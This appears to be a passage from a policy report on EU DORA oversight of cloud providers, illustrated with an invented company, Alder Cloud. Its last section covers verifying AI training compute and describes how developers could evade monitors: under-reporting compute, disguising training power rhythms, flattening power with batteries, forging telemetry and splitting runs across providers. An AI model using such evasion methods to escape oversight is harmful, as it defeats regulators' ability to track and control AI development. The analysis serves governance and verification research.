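Alder could probably refuse a visit to premises in Virginia without breaking DORA, because the law requires Alder's consent for the visit. It would still have to answer mandatory requests for information and submit to inspections in the EU.

If an inspection abroad cannot go ahead, Article 36 requires the Lead Overseer to work from the facts and documents it has. The Lead Overseer must also record and explain the consequences of not inspecting, and take them into account in its recommendations. For Alder, it might write that it could not confirm that the Ohio site worked, and recommend that Alder build a separate access system for its European regions. Building that system could cost Alder far more than hosting a few inspectors for a week, so the company has a reason to consent.

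Banks' contracts can also provide access to premises outside the EU. When a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, its supervisor and any outside auditor the bank appoints unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. DORA does not limit these rights to premises in the EU, so a bank could send an auditor to Virginia even if Alder had refused the Lead Overseer entry. But Alder and the bank can agree on other forms of assurance if a visit would affect other customers' rights. Once the annual oversight plans are in place, a national supervisor also needs the Lead Overseer's agreement before it takes measures concerning Alder.

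The same contracts must oblige the provider to cooperate fully with on-site inspections by the Lead Overseer. This obligation seems unlikely to count as Alder's consent to an inspection outside the EU, though a bank might argue that it does. Article 36 requires the provider's consent to such an inspection and makes no exception for general promises to customers. But a refusal could still lead to a dispute between Alder and the bank over whether Alder had broken the contract.

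### Agreements with foreign authorities

DORA provides for two kinds of cooperation agreement. Article 36 requires the EU supervisory authorities to make arrangements with foreign authorities so that inspections abroad run smoothly. These arrangements must cover coordination, information exchange, prompt notice from the foreign authority when a critical provider appears to have broken that country's law, and how a representative of the foreign authority can join an inspection if needed. Article 44 allows broader agreements on technology risk in finance, for example to develop good practices for reviewing providers' controls and their response to incidents. Every five years, the supervisory authorities must send the EU institutions a confidential report on their discussions with foreign authorities.

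It is unclear whether an inspection can go ahead without an Article 36 agreement. Such an agreement is not among the conditions for a visit, but according to DORA's recitals, the powers abroad need to be "fully anchored" in these agreements, and the guide treats an agreement as part of the process. A Lead Overseer that inspected a site without one would take a legal risk, even if the provider and the foreign authority had no objection.

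Before signing an agreement, the supervisory authorities check whether the foreign authority's secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. According to EIOPA, they consider what the foreign law treats as confidential, who must keep it secret, how the authority may use it, when it may pass it on and what happens if someone breaks the rules. Secrecy matters to providers because the records might describe unrepaired security flaws, and a foreign authority that had to publish the records on request could expose the providers' customers to attack.

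### The agreement with the United Kingdom

The three European authorities signed their memorandum with the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on 14 January 2026, according to the EBA's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The European authorities had judged the British secrecy rules equivalent to the EU's.

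Under Britain's own regime, the Treasury designates "critical third parties" and three financial regulators oversee them. The first four were companies in the AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups, and oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The memorandum's procedures work best for companies that both the EU and Britain have designated.

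Suppose that Britain has also designated Alder, and the Lead Overseer wants to inspect its London office on 1 June 2027. Unless the visit is urgent, the Lead Overseer must notify the British regulators at least six weeks ahead, by 20 April. The notice must include the purpose, the expected dates and the inspectors' names. If Alder has consented and the regulators do not respond within 15 business days, the Lead Overseer may assume that they do not object. The British regulators can also help review documents, and the Lead Overseer must consider what they already know when it decides what to inspect.

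In an urgent case, the minimum notice is three weeks, about as long as the 15 business days after which silence counts as clearance. A Lead Overseer that relied on silence might therefore get clearance only as the inspection was due to start, so it would need a quick reply after a serious outage.

The procedure is less helpful for critical providers that Britain has not designated. The British regulators do not consider themselves the relevant authority for these companies, so a lack of objection from them does not count. They would try to direct the Lead Overseer to another British authority, or tell it that none existed. The Treasury's first four designations did not include the British companies Colt and LSEG Data and Risk, so an EU inspection of their London offices could be harder to arrange than an inspection of AWS's.

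British regulators appear to face fewer restrictions when they want to inspect a site in the EU. Pinsent Masons noted that the memorandum requires them to notify the EU authorities and say whether the provider has consented, but does not state that they need that consent or the authorities' permission. The memorandum creates no legal rights or duties, so it does not give them a right to enter the site. The firm expected that they would have to deal with national regulators, such as BaFin in Germany.

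Each side can refuse to cooperate if a request would break its own law, be unduly burdensome or harm the public interest. The memorandum also includes a promise of help with uncooperative providers, but only those that both sides have designated and that are headquartered in the EU or Britain. This covers AWS only if its headquarters are taken to be those of its Luxembourg subsidiary rather than those of the American group.

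### The United States

As of September 2026, EIOPA listed only British authorities among those whose secrecy rules had passed the DORA test. The European authorities must complete that test before signing a memorandum, which suggests they had not yet concluded one with an American authority. Negotiations could still have been under way, since they can take place long before either side announces anything.

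The American government might object to EU officials inspecting a data centre in Virginia under DORA, because it sees European technology rules as unfair to American companies. Its best-known complaints concern other laws, particularly the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms. In February 2025, a White House memorandum threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies, but the memorandum did not mention DORA. American bank supervisors also have reason to cooperate with the EU, since they examine some of the same providers.

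### Do the authorities have enough leverage?

Clancy and Pielichata reported in January 2026 that risk managers questioned the regime's reach in the United States. However, the first list did include some EU subsidiaries.

The guide and the British memorandum suggest that an American provider that wants to keep its European financial customers has good reason to cooperate, even though its headquarters are outside the EU. The European Supervisory Authorities say that, where applicable, they designate the parent company and can oversee every subsidiary that provides the relevant services. They can also send the EU subsidiary binding demands for records held anywhere in the group.

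This answer is fairly strong for documents, but for AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, the published list names European subsidiaries, not the American parents. If only the subsidiary is the critical provider, its parent is legally closer to a subcontractor. The Lead Overseer could still require the subsidiary to supply information about the parent's work for it. But the Lead Overseer might not be able to address a decision to the parent, and the subsidiary could say that the parent had refused to hand over the records.

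The risk managers' doubts seem justified for physical access. A visit requires the parent's consent, even if the designation is at group level or the subsidiary is well staffed. This requirement also weakens the demand for documents. If Alder's headquarters sent Dublin an edited log, staff there might pass it on in good faith. Inspectors could compare it with the original in Virginia only if headquarters let them in.

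The European Commission must examine these rules in its review of DORA, due by January 2028. It has to assess whether the subsidiary requirement is necessary, whether it makes oversight of foreign providers effective, and how it affects EU firms' access to services from abroad.

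## Recommendations, penalties and pressure through the banks

The Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty on a critical provider that refuses to cooperate with an examination, but not on one that cooperates and then declines to fix what the examiners found. Suppose Alder Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections, keeps inspectors out of its Frankfurt data centre. The Lead Overseer can charge it a penalty for each day until it lets them in. If the inspectors get in and find that both power cables run through one duct, the Lead Overseer can only recommend that Alder move a cable. If Alder refuses, the pressure has to come from publicity and from the supervisors of its financial customers.

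### Periodic penalty payments

The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), the part of DORA that contains the penalty rule, allows periodic penalty payments when a provider does not fully comply with:

- a binding demand for information
- a general investigation
- an inspection
- a request for a report on what it has done about a recommendation

The last item covers only the report, not whether the provider followed the recommendation. If Alder truthfully reported that it had left both cables in the duct, it would apparently have done what Article 35 requires. The Lead Overseer also cannot penalise Alder for refusing a visit to its premises in Virginia, because inspections outside the EU need Alder's consent.

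The Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 calendar days after notifying the provider of the measure. If the provider still has not complied, Article 35 states that the Lead Overseer "shall" impose a payment, which appears to leave it no choice. It does have a choice about the amount, since the law sets a maximum but no minimum:

maximum daily payment = 1% × average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year

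If Alder had an annual turnover of €100 billion, its daily average would be about €274 million and it could owe at most about €2.7 million a day. Payments stop when the provider complies, or at the latest six months after the Lead Overseer notifies it of the penalty decision. Alder could therefore owe at most about €500 million in total, or 0.5% of its annual turnover.

When setting the penalty within that limit, the Lead Overseer must consider how serious the refusal is, how long it has lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how far the provider has cooperated. It must also consult the other two supervisory authorities through the Joint Oversight Network, so that penalties for similar refusals are consistent.

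The calculation depends on whether the turnover is the provider's or its group's. Article 35 refers to the critical provider's turnover and does not mention its group, which matters for companies such as AWS that are on the list through a European subsidiary. If Alder's designated company were a Dublin subsidiary with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would fall to about €274,000 a day, or €50 million over six months, even though the group's turnover was ten times as large. The Lead Overseer might argue that it had designated the whole group, but a provider facing a large payment would have a strong incentive to contest this.

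A penalty of €2.7 million a day should be enough to make a company hand over ordinary maintenance records, but it might not be if the records showed something that could cost the company several billion euros in lost business or lawsuits. It is unclear from Article 35 whether the Lead Overseer could repeat the demand after six months and impose a new series of penalties. If it could not, a rich provider could in principle pay for six months and keep the records.

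A provider can also use the 30-day wait to delay. If Alder held back a log until the thirtieth day, it would owe no penalty, even if the delay had harmed the investigation.

### Publication, defence and appeal

The Lead Overseer must publish every penalty payment it imposes, unless publication would seriously endanger financial markets or do disproportionate damage to those involved. PwC Legal had found no enforcement action by July 2026. A penalty before then would normally have been public, so the absence of published penalties is more informative than the absence of published inspections.

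Before it imposes a penalty payment, the Lead Overseer must let the provider comment on its findings, and it can rely only on those the provider has had a chance to answer. The provider can also see the case file, except for confidential information and the Lead Overseer's internal preparatory documents. Other companies' business secrets are also protected, so if the case against Alder included a complaint from a rival cloud company, Alder might see a version with the rival's prices removed.

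Alder could then appeal to the Board of Appeal, an independent body that the three supervisory authorities share. Under the regulations that established the authorities, it would have three months to file, and the Board would have another three months to decide. An appeal does not stop the payments automatically, but the Board can suspend them. If Alder lost, it could go to the EU courts. Article 35 does not specify whether the six-month limit keeps running during a suspension, so a suspension might use up much of the time in which the penalty could have any effect.

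If Alder does not pay, the Lead Overseer can enforce the payment under the civil procedure rules of the member state where the inspection or access was due to take place. For the Frankfurt data centre, this would be Germany, whose courts would hear complaints about how the enforcement was carried out. The money goes to the general EU budget, not to the supervisory authorities.

### What a Lead Overseer can recommend

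Article 35 names four subjects in particular:

- **Security and quality.** The Lead Overseer can recommend, for example, that a provider install security updates faster or encrypt more of its data.
- **Terms of service.** These include the technical conditions under which banks use the service, where changing them could remove a single point of failure or limit the damage from one.
- **Planned subcontracting.** The Lead Overseer can raise the risks of a new arrangement before the provider signs it.
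- **Refraining from subcontracting.** This applies only if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work concerns a critical or important function, and the Lead Overseer sees a clear and serious risk to financial firms or to the EU's financial stability.

A recommendation must follow from a specific finding. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, it also indicates how sensitive the recommendation is, how urgent the repair is and when the provider should finish. They expect simpler repairs to take around three to six months and more complex ones up to one or two years. The overseers decide how much detail to give. They could recommend that Alder be able to move its bank customers from Frankfurt to Dublin within an hour, and let Alder decide whether to buy servers, reserve existing ones or redesign the software.

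### From a recommendation to a refusal

Suppose that after the Frankfurt inspection, the Lead Overseer drafts one recommendation that Alder reroute a cable within six months and another that it add enough capacity in Dublin within two years. Alder receives the draft on 20 July and has 30 days to comment on how the recommendations would affect customers outside finance. It might show that reserving Dublin servers for banks would leave too few for hospitals, and propose building new ones first.

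The Lead Overseer adopts the final version on 21 August and sends it to Alder and to the competent authorities of Alder's financial customers. Alder then has 60 calendar days, until 20 October, to say that it will follow each recommendation or explain why it won't.

Alder accepts the recommendation about the cable. The overseers ask for a remediation plan that sets out what Alder will do and when. They can also request progress reports and supporting documents, and they close the matter when they are satisfied.

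Alder rejects the other recommendation, arguing that banks that want a faster recovery can pay for reserved capacity themselves. If the Lead Overseer finds this convincing, it closes that matter too. A refusal is therefore not always a breach of duty, and a provider's engineers may know of a better solution.

If the Lead Overseer finds the explanation insufficient, or if Alder does not answer within the 60 days, Article 42 of DORA requires the Lead Overseer to name Alder publicly and describe the type and nature of the non-compliance. It must leave out details that the public does not need, and it can withhold the notice if publication would do disproportionate damage or endanger financial stability. This exception could matter most for the largest providers, because a notice that half of Europe's banks depend on a cloud with an unrepaired weakness might alarm those banks' customers and attract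 attackers.

Alder would have little to appeal against at this stage. EU courts do not normally review recommendations, because recommendations are not binding. Alder could more plausibly challenge the decision to name it.

### Pressure through the banks

After its supervisor warns it of the risk, a bank that uses Alder for payments might reserve its own capacity in Dublin, arrange a fallback with another provider or negotiate new terms.

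If a bank does too little, its supervisor must first warn it that an order may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can then require the bank to suspend its use of the service, in part or completely, until the risk has been dealt with. Where necessary, it can require the bank to end the contract. A provider that opposes an inspection in the EU faces the same threat, in addition to the daily payments.

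Before issuing an order, the supervisor must weigh the seriousness of the unaddressed risk against the danger that leaving the provider would interrupt the bank's business. It must also give the bank enough time to change its contracts and carry out its exit plan. If the warning came in January, the supervisor might issue the order in March, almost ten months after the inspectors left Frankfurt, and the bank would only then start leaving the provider.

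Each competent authority decides for the firms it supervises. The ECB supervises the large euro area banks, national authorities supervise the smaller ones, and other authorities supervise insurers and investment firms. One authority might order a suspension while another accepts Alder's explanation. If Alder's refusal could harm much of the financial sector and the authorities' separate warnings have not produced a consistent response, the Lead Overseer can send them an opinion after consulting the Oversight Forum. The opinion is neither binding nor public.

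### Is the threat to make banks leave credible?

The ESAs designate a provider as critical partly because its customers would struggle to replace it. An order for customers to stop using a provider is therefore hardest to carry out when the provider is one that DORA was written to control.

According to the figures from the designation test, 550 of Alder's 600 banks would find it highly difficult to move. If supervisors ordered all 600 to leave, they might cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. If they ordered only the 50 that could move easily to leave, Alder would keep more than nine-tenths of its banking customers. Alder might therefore conclude that supervisors will never order its banks to leave.

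Public naming can hurt a provider even if no bank leaves. A hospital or government choosing a cloud provider might read the notice, and banks that have not yet signed a contract can choose a rival. Large providers also seem to care about their standing with regulators. When Britain designated its first critical third parties, Microsoft and AWS promised to comply with its rules, in statements released with the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. But companies readily make such promises before anyone asks them to do anything expensive. A notice would also have less effect on existing customers, because they would find it hard to leave.

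Partial suspension is a more usable threat. A supervisor could let a bank keep its payments on Alder but order it to stop using a new data analysis service that depended on the same weak recovery arrangements. The supervisor might also be able to block the bank from moving more systems to Alder, since Article 42 covers the "deployment" of a service as well as its use. If many supervisors did this, Alder would grow less while the banks kept running. The approach works less well when the fault is in something every service shares, such as login software, because supervisors can't address it by suspending only a small part of the service.

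Exit plans could make the larger threat of banks leaving a provider believable. DORA requires financial entities to have and sufficiently test exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. At a March 2026 seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a representative of a major American technology company said that it used open technologies so that customers could move a service to another provider or back to their own machines. In an article that Eurofi published for the same seminar, a supervisor urged banks to close their remaining gaps promptly and said that on-site checks of how they manage ICT suppliers would follow. These gaps suggest that many exit plans are not ready for use. Even a good plan may fail if several hundred banks try to move to the same two rivals in the same month.

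A public representative at the seminar suggested that the United States might exploit Europe's dependence on American companies by using their systems in sanctions or retaliation, and called for European alternatives at every level of the technology. These alternatives would also give supervisors more leverage over providers, but would take years to build.

These replies only partly answer the criticism. Supervisors have credible ways to push for a repair that costs less than the bad publicity and lost growth, and rerouting the cable is probably such a repair. They have much less leverage over a hyperscale provider that decides a repair costing billions is not worth making.

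### Binding directions in Britain

Unlike the overseers under DORA, each of the three British regulators can direct a critical third party to do something or to stop doing it. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which Parliament amended in 2023, gives them this power and also lets them make rules for these companies. According to the FCA, designated providers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers, particularly during major incidents.

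| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Require a repair | Recommendation only | Binding direction |
| Daily payments for withholding information | Up to 1% of average daily turnover | None in the rules on critical third parties |
| Name the provider publicly | Yes, after an insufficient answer or none | Yes, after a breach |
| Restrict financial firms' use of the provider | Each competent authority, for its own firms | One notice can cover many firms |
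| Enter premises against resistance | No power of forced entry | With a warrant |
| Challenge a decision | Board of Appeal and EU courts | Tribunal |

A British regulator could direct Alder to add capacity in Dublin by a fixed date. It would normally give its reasons and consider Alder's reply first, but a direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably thinks this necessary.

The law also reduces the risk of being sued for following a direction, which removes one reason to refuse. Suppose an outage leaves Alder with too few servers, and a regulator directs it to restore payment services first. A retailer whose website stays offline might want to sue. If the regulator gave the direction to reduce a threat to the financial system, Alder is not liable in damages for following it, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. DORA offers no similar protection to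 a provider that follows a recommendation.

If Alder ignored the direction, however, the regulators would face the same difficulty as their European counterparts. They can publish a censure, restrict the services that Alder sells to financial firms or forbid those firms to use Alder. The law allows a restriction or ban only if the regulators are satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. A complete ban on a provider that most banks could not replace would probably fail this condition.

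Binding directions still have some value without a credible ban, because many companies treat knowingly breaking the law very differently from rejecting a recommendation, which is a business decision. But neither regime fines a provider for failing to fix a problem it was told to fix. The EU uses daily penalty payments to obtain information, while Britain enforces its binding directions mainly through publicity and restrictions on business.

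British oversight of the first four cloud companies began only in July 2026, so there is little experience to compare yet. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Five of the nine belong to groups that are also on the EU list. The new companies include suppliers of investment software and payment technology, and the Treasury expects the total to stay small.

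The companies on both lists could receive an EU recommendation and a British direction about the same fault. Bloomberg's European director told Wraight that "a coherent global approach will be key". If the EU and Britain wanted the same repair, the British direction might achieve what the EU recommendation could not, at least where European and British banks shared the equipment.

### The debate about changing DORA

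Financial Services Commissioner Maria Luís Albuquerque led a European Commission meeting on DORA with financial firms, consumer groups and civil society on 27 October 2026. They discussed early experience with the law and practical problems in applying it, and Albuquerque said that the rules had to "work well in practice". The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reported no proposal to raise the penalties or make recommendations binding.

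The arguments at the Eurofi seminar in March, an industry and policy event separate from the Commission's work, were more specific. A large cloud provider asked overseers to focus on results rather than prescribe methods, and to take account of differences between providers. It also wanted EU and national authorities to apply the rules consistently. The European Supervisory Authorities had already partly met the request about methods by saying that recommendations should make the intended outcome clear, whatever internal steps the provider takes. The provider would probably be less happy with binding directions, particularly if they specified how to fix a problem.

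An official at the seminar asked whether the EU might eventually need a central structure for cyber supervision. The official noted that bank supervision and the fight against money laundering had both moved from national authorities towards the EU level, and thought the number of bodies now involved in cyber oversight could cause inefficiency. A central body could decide once whether financial firms should stop using an Alder service, instead of leaving the decision to dozens of authorities, but it would not make Alder easier to replace.

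Binding directions would let a Lead Overseer require a repair without having to threaten the banks. Combined with the existing daily penalty payments, they would also put the cost of refusing on the provider. However, an overseer with four or five people per provider could order a change that made a complex system less reliable, and it would then share the blame for the next outage. EU case law also limits how much discretion legislators can give to agencies such as the EBA, so a broad power to redesign a company's network could face a legal challenge. A power limited to serious faults that the provider has refused to repair would be easier to defend against both objections.

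The Commission could propose such a power after its review of DORA, due by January 2028. Article 58 requires the review to cover some of the Lead Overseer's powers over subcontracting outside the EU. It does not require the Commission to consider the size of the penalties or whether recommendations should be binding, but the review may cover more than the subjects listed.

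## What an inspector could check about AI training compute

Four quantities determine how much computing goes into training a model:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × time

Suppose an AI developer rents 50,000 chips from Alder Cloud, the invented company from earlier sections. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, but spends part of its time waiting for data or other chips. The developer achieves 40% of the peak, a share engineers call utilisation. The cluster performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

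The developer then reports half that total. An inspector who has counted the chips and confirmed the rental dates still cannot tell whether the report is true. The developer might have run all the chips at 20% utilisation, or trained the model on 25,000 of them and used the rest for other work. These checks give only a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the amount the cluster could have performed at full utilisation.

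A ceiling is more useful for small clusters. A thousand of these chips could perform at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 58 days, half the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so the inspector could rule out a training run above the threshold in that time without knowing what the chips were running.

Even the ceiling depends on how the developer represents numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the top speed of Nvidia's A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. An inspector who assumed 16-bit numbers when the developer used 8-bit integers could set the ceiling at half its true level.

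The inspector and the developer must also agree on what to count. Training repeats a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as many operations. To save memory, developers often discard results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, a run that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP without this recalculation would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the chips. The difference of 10^25 FLOP is as large as the AI Act's threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warned that a developer might exploit this gap to hide other computing.

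### Where the proposals came from

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system of chip inspections modelled partly on nuclear inspections. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.) It has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a "training transcript" with the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, so that inspectors can check whether the training it describes would have produced the saved copies.
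- Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a hidden run used 5,000 of Alder's 50,000 chips, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one chip from that run. But sampling works only if the inspectors can trust the chips' records, and Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

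*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives the cloud provider a larger role and compares the provider to a bank that verifies its customers' identities and reports suspicious transactions. A provider could check what a developer tells the government against its own billing and maintenance records.

They distinguished two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's computing. It can multiply the capacity of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or it can use measurements of how busy the chips were. Using the first method, they estimated that reaching 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip, those figures give almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so even a careful estimate can be well off if the assumed peak is different.

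### Who holds the evidence

Some of the records in the table resemble records a Lead Overseer can demand about services to banks. The third column applies when a cloud provider rents chips to a developer. A developer that owns the data centre controls most of the evidence itself.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Visible to the cloud without reading customer data? | What a visit adds | How it could mislead |
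|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and serial numbers | Data centre owner, with sales records at the chip maker | Yes | A physical count | It includes idle chips and misses those at other sites |
| Power and cooling records | Data centre operator and electricity company | Yes | A check of the meters, or a chance to install new ones | The same energy can support different amounts of computing |
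| Network layout | Data centre operator | Yes | A check of cables and switches | It shows which chips could work together, but not whether they did |
| Job scheduler logs | Whoever assigns work to the chips, often the developer | Only if the cloud runs the scheduler | Copies from the original system and explanations from staff | The developer may mislabel or delete jobs |
| Billing and customer identity | Cloud provider | Yes | Little | A customer may leave rented chips idle or use another company's name |
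| Records made by the chips | Data centre operator, and sometimes the developer | Usually | A check that the readings come from the installed chips | Whoever controls the software may forge them |

A visit is particularly useful for checking the inventory. Alder could email a list of 50,000 serial numbers, but someone has to enter the building to check that the chips are there and that the next hall does not contain 10,000 more. The inspector could also compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. If the manufacturer had sold Alder 70,000 chips, Alder would have to explain where the other 20,000 were.

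Billing records need less checking on site. Heim and colleagues thought it would be very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the records of which machines they rented and for how long. Customers can falsify their identity more easily, so a developer might rent chips through several seemingly unrelated companies. A cloud provider could also be wrong about what a customer did with the machines, because rented machines may sit idle.

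The network can provide stronger evidence. Training one large model requires fast connections because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. If Alder connected its chips in groups of 128 with only slow links between groups, they would be poorly suited to training a large model but could still answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most promising near-term methods because inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without reading the developer's code. However, slow links could also interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the evidence.

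A job scheduler is the program that assigns tasks to chips. Its logs could show that 25,000 chips trained a model while the other 25,000 served customers, which would directly answer the question about the developer's report. But a customer that rents a whole cluster may run its own scheduler, and the cloud provider might then know only that it rented out the machines. The logs might also label a training job "customer service".

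*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that developers log every job's user, chip type, period and GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). Developers would also estimate idle time, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use, and a third-party auditor would check the published totals. Dean and Larsen thought this basic method was too easy to cheat, but argued that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, an estimate not based on a trial at a developer.

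Confidential computing uses chips that hide a customer's work from the cloud provider, and some of these chips can also produce a signed statement about that work. Such a statement might let a developer prove how much computing a job used without revealing the model, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use.

### How much computing a power meter can reveal

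Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might seem a good way to check a developer's total. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and where the chip stores its data. A developer could run its declared work cheaply and use the energy it saved for hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derived a limit on how much hidden work the energy would allow. In simplified form, it is:

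maximum hidden work = (declared work × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The overhead includes cooling and the power that idle chips use. A simple example ignores this overhead and assumes that the declared work is 10^26 operations, each using between 1 and 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If hidden operations use as little as 1 picojoule each, the meter reading cannot rule out another 5 × 10^25. The chips' free time also limits how many hidden operations they could perform.

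The researchers measured the relevant energy use on A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The 116% was a deliberately cautious upper limit, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41% while using the same energy as work done as declared. With further restrictions, such as letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%.

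Alder's 50,000 chips have a capacity of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 58 days. If the 5.9% result applied to them, about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could remain hidden, which is more than the AI Act's threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which an inspector cannot confirm from the meter.

Cooling records provide a rough check on the electricity meter, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They do not solve the main problem of distinguishing hidden computing from declared computing, because both produce the same amount of heat per unit of electricity.

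### Telling training from use of a finished model

Running a finished model, called inference, requires the same chips and much of the same arithmetic as training, but the work varies differently over time. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate, exchange results, then calculate again, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference serves requests that arrive at different times, so it usually has no such steady rhythm.

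In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a method for detecting this rhythm and tracking it as it speeds up or slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Monthly electricity bills would therefore be useless, and many existing logs might be too coarse.

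Gargiulo and Kulp measured much closer to the chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. The brief step in which training software updates the model left a particularly recognisable pattern in the current.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. These readings show how hard a chip is working without exposing the customer's model or data.

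| Method | Test | Main result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Simulated data centre | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method caught at least 87% of those runs within a day |
| Probe on one chip's power cables | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | Separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy | Detected at least 99% for three disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
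| Chips' own readings | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | Classified 98.2% correctly, with 3.06% false positives | Classified 43–87% correctly in the hardest cases |

Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter varied the amount of work between updates to the model, making the rhythm irregular. In a small experiment, it required 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that applied to a large run, hiding one that normally needed 10^26 FLOP would take almost 2 × 10^26. The disguises tested on the single H200 reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

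These results are encouraging, but an inspector should not treat a flag as proof that a job was training. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a cloud provider that checked 10,000 non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 306. Heim and colleagues had already warned that an error rate of 5% might be too high for automatic reports to a regulator. Before reporting a job, the provider could ask the customer for an explanation or compare the result with other records.

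The facility method has not yet been tested on a real data centre with many chips. Some inference jobs, such as a large batch of tests, might also have a regular rhythm. A developer could also flatten the pattern at the meter by installing batteries that charge when the chips are less busy and discharge when the chips need more power. Data centres may install such equipment simply to protect the electricity grid. A visit would help because an inspector could find the batteries and place a second meter between them and the chips.

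The reliability of the readings also depends on who collects them. A customer renting machines from Alder controls its own software but not the system underneath it, so Alder could probably collect reliable readings. A developer that owns its data centre could forge them, or replay earlier readings while the chips did something else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements for cases where the inspector trusts neither the computer nor the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in November 2026 that the secure monitoring software needed to prevent forgery did not yet exist.

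An external probe avoids that problem, but Gargiulo and Kulp expected it to need continuous monitoring on site. A visit of a few days would also come too late if training had finished the month before. The inspector would then have to rely on existing records or on meters installed before the run began.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference harder to define. A model produces many answers, software scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the answers is inference, but also a necessary part of training. Dean and Larsen classify this work as the developer's internal inference and separately track customer use that later feeds into training. An inspector could therefore classify every job correctly and still get the wrong total if the rules did not say which jobs to include.

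### Runs split across sites or providers

A developer can split a training run between cloud providers. It could use Alder's 50,000 chips for 29 days, save the partly trained model, and continue for another 29 days at a rival cloud. Each provider would see 5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the whole run used 10^26. Banks face a similar problem when criminals split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting limit.

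Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. If a developer split its training between two providers, both would see a customer with enough chips to perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and either could tell the regulator that the customer might be training a large model. The regulator could then compare the dates. This would be harder if the developer used different company names, or if one of the providers was in a country that did not share its records.

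An inspector might be able to spot the transfer in network traffic, but could easily miss it. A trillion-parameter model (parameters are its adjustable numbers) might take up about 16 terabytes when saved in a form that allows training to continue. Sending that much data would take a little over 20 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. The cloud provider could see the transfer's size and destination, but would not normally know whether it contained a model or a customer's backup.

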